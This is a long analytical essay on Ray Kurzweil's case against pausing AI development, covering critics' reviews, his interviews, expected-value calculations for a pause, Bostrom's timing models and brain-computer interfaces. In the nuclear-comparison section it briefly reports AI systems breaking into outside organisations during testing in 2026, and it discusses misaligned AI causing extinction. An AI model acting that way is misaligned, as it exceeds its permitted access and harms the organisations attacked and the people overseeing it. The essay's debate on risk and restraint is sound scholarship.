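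Rich is right that such a forecast can discourage the effort it depends on. Societies adapt to new technologies because people write safety rules, sue manufacturers and demand reforms, and they are less likely to do so if they believe that adaptation will happen anyway. Kurzweil explains his confidence in the book's introduction, where he writes that people cannot comprehend the Singularity with their present intelligence, but that as it happens "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". Society's ability to cope would then depend on people merging with AI, which has so far progressed much more slowly than AI itself.

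The charge of fatalism fits the Time essay less well, since Kurzweil writes there that the results will depend on what governments do. Rich's review is mostly about nanobots, immortality and Kurzweil's view of art and does not discuss the argument about misaligned AI.

Honigmann focuses on politics. He calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics" and gives the example of 3D-printed guns that scanners cannot detect, which Kurzweil says will require a thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies. Kurzweil also writes that the idea of wealthy elites hoarding the new abundance rests on a misunderstanding. In response, Honigmann asks whether Kurzweil has ever met any of the wealthy elite.

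Honigmann's more important argument is about timing. He expects every technology in the book to create losers in the short term faster than it improves life for society as a whole, and he sees no sign that political systems are getting exponentially better at handling such problems. Kurzweil has good evidence that technology has raised living standards over long periods, but an average over two centuries is weak evidence of whether a government can get through ten very disruptive years. A political breakdown during those years could make an AI disaster more likely.

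The Cato reviewer's views are much closer to Kurzweil's. He largely shares what he calls Kurzweil's "permissionless" attitude, that innovators should not need prior approval, and he dislikes the European precautionary principle. Yet he too worries that Kurzweil's laissez-faire view "may be naive". He thinks Kurzweil fails to recognise that governments might use AI to monitor, censor and control their own citizens, and he wants clear and accountable legal limits.

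This worry is justified, though Kurzweil had written in 2005 that governments could abuse surveillance and had asked for oversight by judges and legislators. The reviewer is less fair when he says that Kurzweil ignores the risk of an advanced AI starting a nuclear war. Kurzweil begins the Time essay with an AI authorized to stop a nuclear attack, and asks how much discretion it should have. But he does not answer this question, and he relies on AI to make nuclear command systems safer.

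### Kurzweil's interviews since 2024

In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), host Ira Flatow asked whether AI needed checks and balances to stop it getting out of hand. "Yes and no," Kurzweil replied. He wanted "some more guidelines" but thought there were already many. He said companies were highly motivated to avoid releasing something very harmful because they would face a lot of liability.

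Liability is a sensible addition to Kurzweil's market argument, because it lets people who never bought the product claim compensation. It works best when the victims can identify the cause and the company can afford to pay. It gives little protection against a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue it.

Kurzweil also said that companies "put more effort into avoiding problems than creating the new developments". He gave no figures, and the best-known public commitment is evidence against his claim. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, which would have left most of it for other work. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the month before the interview. Companies also do safety work outside such teams, and making a product reliable is partly safety work, but Kurzweil's claim needs much better evidence.

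Kurzweil was more cautious about particular problems. He called fake statements and pictures probably the biggest problem AI posed for the 2024 American election, since they would most likely appear just before the vote, when nobody would have time to sort them out. This is a small example of a working defence arriving too late. He also said that an intelligent person who was "not of right mind" could be a problem, again treating the danger as human misuse.

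When Flatow asked what concerned him most about the approach to the Singularity, Kurzweil said that people would have to make changes much more quickly. The railways destroyed many jobs over decades, he said, and AI would do the same much faster. He expected government programmes to guarantee people a basic income and thought the harder problem would be finding satisfying work. He did not suggest slowing the technology to give people more time.

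In the same interview he kept his prediction of 2029 for human-level AI but thought it would probably come sooner. In 2014 he had used that date as a reassurance, arguing that there was time to devise ethical standards because human-level AI was still fifteen years away. By 2024 he thought five years or fewer remained, but he was about as optimistic as before.

Kurzweil spoke about the dangers of AI again in an interview for the podcast *Intelligent Machines*, apparently in 2025. *Beyond AGI*, an AI-generated, human-edited summary from the podcast's network, TWiT, quotes him as saying that the threats "are real and serious, but it's not an alien invasion". He had used the same comparison in New York in November 2005. According to the summary, he also said that humanity had so far avoided nuclear catastrophe despite dire predictions, and that "we must train AI to mirror human reasoning".

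Training of this kind could make an AI easier to understand, since people know roughly how other people think. But human reasoning includes self-interest and deceit, so developers would have to choose which parts to copy. An AI that only copied human thinking might also never become much better than people at solving problems. According to TWiT, Kurzweil cited AlphaGo Zero as a pivotal achievement in the same conversation. That program was given only the rules of Go and surpassed human players by playing against itself. Kurzweil admires the AI that relies least on human reasoning, but he did not explain how to make such a system think like a person.

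Kurzweil again argued that the future would not be a contest of "us versus AI" because people would merge with it. He now said that merging would not require surgery or wearing anything, but he offered only broad possibilities, such as virtual reality and devices that detect brain activity from outside the head. External devices can already pick up some brain signals, but they are a long way from adding to a person's intelligence. Subsense, which he advises, is trying to build a brain interface out of nanoparticles, also without surgery.

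His contribution to Fortune in November 2026 is more philosophical. He says the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers, and that language and purpose are already inside machines that people created. He concludes, "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." By this definition, merger cannot make people less human, however much it changes them. But this settles Joy's old worry about merger only by choosing a definition, and somebody who values particular human relationships, emotions or limits has no reason to accept that definition.

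The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more serious difficulty in the same feature. She argues that even if microchips could preserve consciousness, someone who made too many changes might unknowingly end their own life and be replaced by a different person. Kurzweil could answer that people change enormously between childhood and old age without dying, but Schneider is concerned with far larger and faster changes, and philosophers have no agreed test for whether a person has survived them. If she is right, large numbers of people could lose their lives by adopting Kurzweil's protection against AI.

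## Whether one can accept the danger and reject restraint

Kurzweil accepts that AI could cause human extinction but opposes halting its development. These views are less opposed than they seem, because he rejects only broad restraint, which would stop a whole field or all of its most advanced work. He supports safety regulation, a ban on most self-copying nanobots and secrecy for the genomes of deadly viruses, and in 2005 he allowed for short, well-defined moratoriums. However, most of these limits concern biology and nanotechnology, and for AI he has endorsed little beyond regulation in general terms.

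Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone would normally want to stop it or at least slow it down, but Kurzweil wants neither. His beliefs could be consistent and still be false, so it helps to examine their consistency and truth separately.

### The argument in numbered premises

Kurzweil has never set out his argument step by step, but his writings from 2005 to 2024 support this reconstruction:

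1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.
2. AI will also bring enormous benefits, so delaying it costs lives.
3. Nobody can stop AI development everywhere without a worldwide totalitarian state.
4. Trying to stop it would increase the danger, because responsible developers would obey and others would carry on.
5. People can reduce the danger in other ways, such as defences, alignment research, better institutions and eventually merger.
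6. Therefore society should keep developing AI and rely on these other measures.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated ethical assumption that society should choose the policy with the best expected results. Some people would reject this, perhaps because they believe nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent, even when the expected results are good. On that view, the danger alone is reason enough to halt AI. Kurzweil could reply that people also die without their consent when society holds back a cure. But many ethical traditions treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, so this reply does not settle the matter.

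### Whether the premises are consistent

The claim that AI is dangerous is compatible with the case against a halt, because the first concerns what will happen if development continues and the second concerns what will happen if people try to stop it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if development continues. A successful halt would lower it to 5 per cent, but a failed one would leave the work to less careful developers and raise it to 15 per cent. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent should expect the attempt to raise the risk to 13 per cent, and can oppose it while still finding a 10 per cent risk appalling.

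The result depends heavily on how much harm a failed attempt would do. If failure raised the risk to only 11 per cent, a one-in-six chance of success would be enough to justify trying. Kurzweil and the supporters of a halt can therefore agree completely about the danger of AI and disagree only about politics and enforcement.

Two of Kurzweil's reasons for rejecting restraint are in some tension. He argues that nobody can slow AI down and that delaying its medical benefits would lead to deaths, but if a ban cannot slow AI down, it cannot delay those benefits. He can use both reasons only if a ban would stop the beneficial work while the dangerous work continued. He claimed this in the 2005 chapter, where he wrote that underground research would favour destructive applications.

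The claim is plausible for engineered viruses, because a small secret laboratory could make one without contributing anything to medicine. It is less plausible for the most advanced AI, because the same models, trained in enormous data centres, provide both the benefits and the dangers. A country that ignored a ban would probably get both, so the world would lose fewer benefits than Kurzweil suggests.

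His position is therefore consistent as long as he believes that a halt is impossible or would make matters worse. But he has to believe this about the particular restraint he is rejecting. Stopping all AI research forever might well require a totalitarian state, but a short pause by a handful of companies would not.

### What a six-month delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. The assumptions most generous to Kurzweil are that AI will eventually prevent all these deaths and that a six-month pause would delay this by exactly six months. The pause would then result in 30 million deaths, or about 0.37 per cent of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

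Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. If only they count, and every death counts equally, the pause prevents more deaths than it causes when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. A fall from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent would be enough.

More generally, a pause of T years has to lower the risk by more than b × D × T / N, where D is the number of deaths that AI could prevent each year, N is the number of people alive and b is the share of the benefits that the pause delays. The table changes one assumption at a time.

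| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the pause |
|---|---|
| Six months, all benefits delayed, only living people count | 0.37 percentage points, or 1 in 273 |
| The pause delays only a tenth of the benefits | 0.037 points, or about 1 in 2,700 |
| The pause lasts ten years | 7.3 points, or about 1 in 14 |
| Future generations count, on Bostrom's 2003 estimate | about 1 in 2 billion |

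A small value of b is realistic for a pause like the one proposed in 2023, because researchers could have kept using existing models and specialised medical systems, and new drugs would still have needed human trials. The calculation also leaves out some harms of delay. AI could relieve illness and poverty that do not kill, and it might help prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic.

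Counting future generations changes the result much more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support so many people that every second of delay wastes a vast number of possible lives. But because the future could last for billions of years, a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only about one in two billion.

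Kurzweil hopes that intelligence from Earth will eventually spread through the universe, so he cannot easily reply that only living people matter. He could reply that a pause might become permanent. If humanity never built advanced AI, it might lose most of that future without going extinct. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports a careful delay but not abandoning AI.

None of these thresholds supports a pause if Kurzweil is right that it would increase the danger. A pause that raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point would cause an expected 82 million deaths, in addition to the 30 million from delay. The effect may also be uncertain. If a pause is equally likely to lower the risk by one point or raise it by half a point, it lowers the risk by a quarter of a point on average. That is too little to justify a pause if only living people count, but far more than enough if future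 generations do.

The lives lost to delay are a decisive reason against a pause only if pausing would barely change the risk of extinction. Nobody has measured how much it would change that risk, and Kurzweil offers no estimate.

### Bostrom's argument for speed and a late pause

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that delay does harm, considering only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so existing people are not safe in a world without superintelligence either.

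Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

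These limits sound like strong support for Kurzweil, but they do not bear on a temporary pause. A patient who would accept terrible odds over no operation at all should still wait six months if a much better surgeon is about to arrive. Bostrom therefore goes on to calculate the best time to launch. He assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and that safety research steadily reduces it at a rate r. If people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, the best waiting time is

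t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.22. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the best wait is 3.2 years, which lowers the risk to about 10 per cent. This wait is long enough for several six-month pauses.

Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. His rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies only about 0.76 per cent, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. With a realistic death rate, the best delay in the example rises to around eight years. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, since by then many more of today's population would be dying each year.

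Bostrom's later models distinguish between the periods before and after developers can build human-level AI. He expects safety research to be most productive just after that point, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios the best policy, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach human-level AI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment.

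Bostrom's argument is a better reason for refusing to sign the 2023 letter than any Kurzweil gave. On Bostrom's assumptions, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have come too early to add much safety. But the same reasoning supports a pause once human-level AI is available, which Kurzweil expects by 2029 at the latest, so he would need a different argument to reject that later pause.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Some are Kurzweil's own worries, such as work moving underground or governments building a totalitarian system to enforce the rules. Others strengthen his case. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause later. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would shift research towards weapons. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could leap forward when it ended, leaving people no chance to adapt to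 the stages in between.

A list of possible failures does not show how likely they are, and the failures do not apply equally to every kind of pause. Bostrom takes a relatively favorable view of a pause in which a leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement and ends by itself when competitors catch up. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone its next main training run looks much like this kind of pause.

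Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has provoked strong disagreement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom states that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the preface to the forum version, he adds that a full judgement must include other important factors. He had planned a second analysis focused on existential risk but set it aside because the text was already long. Judging by his 2003 article, that analysis would allow much longer delays.

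Bostrom's paper also shows that people have different interests in the timing: old and sick people have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long delay, while healthy young people have time to wait. Kurzweil, who is 78 and hopes to live until technology defeats ageing, is in the group with the most to gain from speed. A policy that suits him could be a bad gamble for a child, though this does not make his arguments wrong.

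### The years before merger

Kurzweil claims that AI "will be us," but he expects human-level AI to arrive several years before people can connect their brains to it.

In 2026, brain-computer interfaces are medical aids used by very few people. In *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, Forlini (2026) describes a robotic arm drilling into a patient's skull to fit the implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The implant's 64 hair-thin wires pick up signals from neurons, which lets the user type or play video games without moving. In late November the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman reports that American regulators had just allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that could support an application to sell the device. Neuralink's software works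 out which movements the user intends and turns them into commands.

*China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 13 March China's regulator gave the world's first commercial approval of an implanted brain-computer interface. A patient in Shanghai received the device on 13 July, ten years after a car accident impaired his use of his hand.

| Device | How it reaches the brain | Use and status in late 2026 |
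|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Wires inserted into brain tissue | More than 30 participants; pivotal trial allowed in the US |
| Synchron Stentrode | Implant that does not require opening the skull | 15 people; not yet on sale |
| Neuracle NEO | Sensors resting on the brain's outer membrane | On sale in China since March; helps patients move a hand |
| Subsense | Nanoparticles inhaled through the nose, controlled by a magnetic cap | Laboratory work and experiments on mice |

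These devices let people with paralysis do things that others do with their hands, but they don't make anybody more intelligent. The product closest to Kurzweil's hopes, from Subsense, the company he advises, is the least advanced. At the event announcing his appointment, the company showed a non-working model of the cap, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

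Kurzweil would point out that early numbers always look small on an exponential curve. By Forlini's count, Neuralink and Synchron together had gone from 17 users to 41 in about a year. If that growth continued, a billion people would have implants in about 2046, close to his date for the Singularity. But the growth of two small trials is weak evidence of what will happen when millions of healthy people have to decide whether to have brain surgery. Even at that rate, most people would still lack an interface for well over a decade after human-level AI. People in the industry told Forlini they expected merging minds and machines to take decades.

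AI could shorten the wait for brain-computer interfaces by speeding up research. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, credits advances in AI with helping to bring the interfaces into clinical use. However, if superhuman AI has to design the interfaces, people will depend on its goodwill before the merger that is supposed to secure that goodwill.

Kurzweil's other reply is that the merger has already begun. In the 2024 essay, he writes that "we are already a human-machine civilization", and in Fortune he describes putting language inside a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". In that broad sense, AI is already part of humanity. But Hibbard's objection still applies, since nuclear weapons come from human civilisation too. Any protection would have to come from a close connection, which does not yet exist. At the Subsense event, Kurzweil himself called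 smartphones a barrier between people and the power of AI.

If merging with AI is the best protection, the gap between the arrival of human-level AI and that of brain interfaces is a reason to want the AI later or the interfaces sooner. Kurzweil is helping with the interfaces but has not asked for a delay in AI.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Kurzweil bases much of his hope on countries not having used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, yet he considers it very difficult to restrict the development of any basic AI capability. The two views are compatible because one concerns use and the other development. Governments still built around 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. Kurzweil recognizes the distinction, since he points out that China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons. The nuclear record therefore offers hope mainly about deliberate misuse, because a government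 might refrain from attacking another with AI if it feared retaliation or public outrage.

The record gives much less reason for hope about misaligned AI. Unlike a warhead, which does nothing until somebody launches it, an AI system can act on its own during development. The systems that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so while companies were still testing them. Restraint in using AI would not have prevented those break-ins, because nobody had decided to attack anyone.

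Eight decades without nuclear war are also weaker evidence of wisdom than they appear. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The record is therefore compatible with a 1 per cent annual risk, which would make nuclear war more likely than not over the next century.

Kurzweil has a reasonable reply in the 2005 chapter, where he recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American government on nuclear strategy, put the likelihood of nuclear Armageddon close to 100 per cent. Von Neumann was very well informed and still much too pessimistic, and people who predict disaster from AI could be making the same mistake. This is a good reason not to treat a catastrophe as certain, but it does not show that the probability is low enough to make restraint unnecessary.

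Governments have also had some success in limiting the development of nuclear weapons, which Kurzweil does not mention. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine do today, and South Africa dismantled the small arsenal it had built. A treaty, inspections and pressure from allies all contributed. AI is harder to control in some ways, since anybody can copy a finished model, unlike plutonium. Still, the example that gives Kurzweil hope suggests that governments can limit development as well as use, at least partly and for several decades.

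### Inevitability as an argument

In 2005 Kurzweil called strong AI inevitable. He is probably right if he meant only that somebody will build it eventually, provided that civilisation survives. But restraint would be pointless only if people could not change when it arrives or how safe it is. His theory does not support that claim, because the law of accelerating returns depends partly on investment, which governments and companies can reduce.

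Kurzweil often points out that computing kept getting cheaper through the Great Depression and two world wars. This shows that the trend can survive enormous disruption, but not that it would survive a deliberate effort to slow it, because nobody was attempting one. In fact, governments paid for some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War.

A belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling. As in the payoff table for the 2023 pause, each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But if they all reason this way, none will stop, and each will treat the others' progress as proof that nobody could have stopped.

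Kurzweil wants society to prepare for what he sees as inevitable by funding defences and improving its institutions. In the 2024 essay he calls it a moral imperative to realise the promise of technology "while mitigating the peril".

Kurzweil judges different kinds of cooperation by different standards. He thinks countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI, but he hopes they will strengthen their institutions and distribute AI's powers widely. Those aims need cooperation from many of the same governments and companies. His best reply is that some safety measures work even when others do not join in. A country that develops a vaccine protects its own people whatever its rivals do, but a country that pauses alone may fall behind. This is a real advantage of defences over restraint, though it applies less well to AI alignment, since one country's well-behaved AI may not protect it from another's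 dangerous one.

Von Neumann's views show that a person can accept Kurzweil's premise without becoming passive. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes at length from a 1955 essay by von Neumann. Von Neumann believed that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and wrote that "for progress there is no cure". But he thought people could still achieve relative safety through a long series of small, correct decisions. One of those decisions might be to slow something down.

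### The proactionary principle and differential technological development

For such decisions, Kurzweil prefers the proactionary principle, which More proposed in 2004. Under this principle, decision-makers should weigh what would be lost by restricting an activity, consider restricting it only when serious harm is reasonably likely, and keep their measures in proportion to the danger.

Much of this is sensible, and it could support a pause. The calculation for a six-month delay follows More's advice by comparing the lives a pause might save with the lives that would be lost because of it. The problem is that he places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Suppose the best estimate is that a pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Counting only living people, it would save an expected 82 million lives and lose 30 million. But nobody could prove such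 a small reduction in risk, so a strict burden of proof would rule out the pause, for an expected net loss of 52 million lives.

The precautionary principle has the opposite problem. Nobody can prove that advanced AI is safe, so a strict version would block it even if the expected benefits were far greater than the risk. Placing the burden of proof on critics makes sense for ordinary inventions, because society can withdraw a bad product and compensate its victims, but neither is possible after extinction. For existential risks, it would be better to compare each side's most reliable estimates than to require proof from either.

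In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that society should speed up technologies that reduce existential risk and slow down those that increase it. Changing the order in which technologies arrive can help even if people eventually invent everything that is possible. Nielsen gives the example of nuclear missiles, which would have been much less dangerous if an effective missile shield had existed before countries deployed them in large numbers.

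Kurzweil accepts about half of this idea. His defence programme would speed up protection against viruses and nanobots, and he describes defences as being in a race with threats. He also tried to slow one danger when he and Joy asked the government to withdraw the 1918 flu genome. For AI, he welcomes faster progress on alignment but has not said which dangerous work should slow down. An obvious candidate is AI that develops improved versions of itself, for which Amodei has proposed a speed limit.

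It is often hard to tell which technologies reduce risk. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop methods for training AI systems to follow people's wishes, but those methods also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought more money into the AI race. Nielsen accepts that brain interfaces might help people against a rogue AI but warns that they could also create new opportunities for misuse. He thinks the deeper problem is how much power AI gives to anyone who has it, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be a catastrophe in the hands of a doomsday cult.

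Nielsen also describes a possibility that Kurzweil's reliance on defence leaves out. Scientists might discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, inexpensive method that a small group could use to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Society could survive some of these recipes by preparing defences in advance. Others might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be avoiding the research that leads to them.

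Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists. But in 2005 Kurzweil described unfriendly strong AI in nearly the same terms, saying there could be no absolute protection against it because it would outwit any defence. If he still believes this, his usual preference for building defences over slowing the threat does not apply to strong AI. He then has more reason to slow strong AI than any other technology he discusses, at least until people know how to give it acceptable goals.
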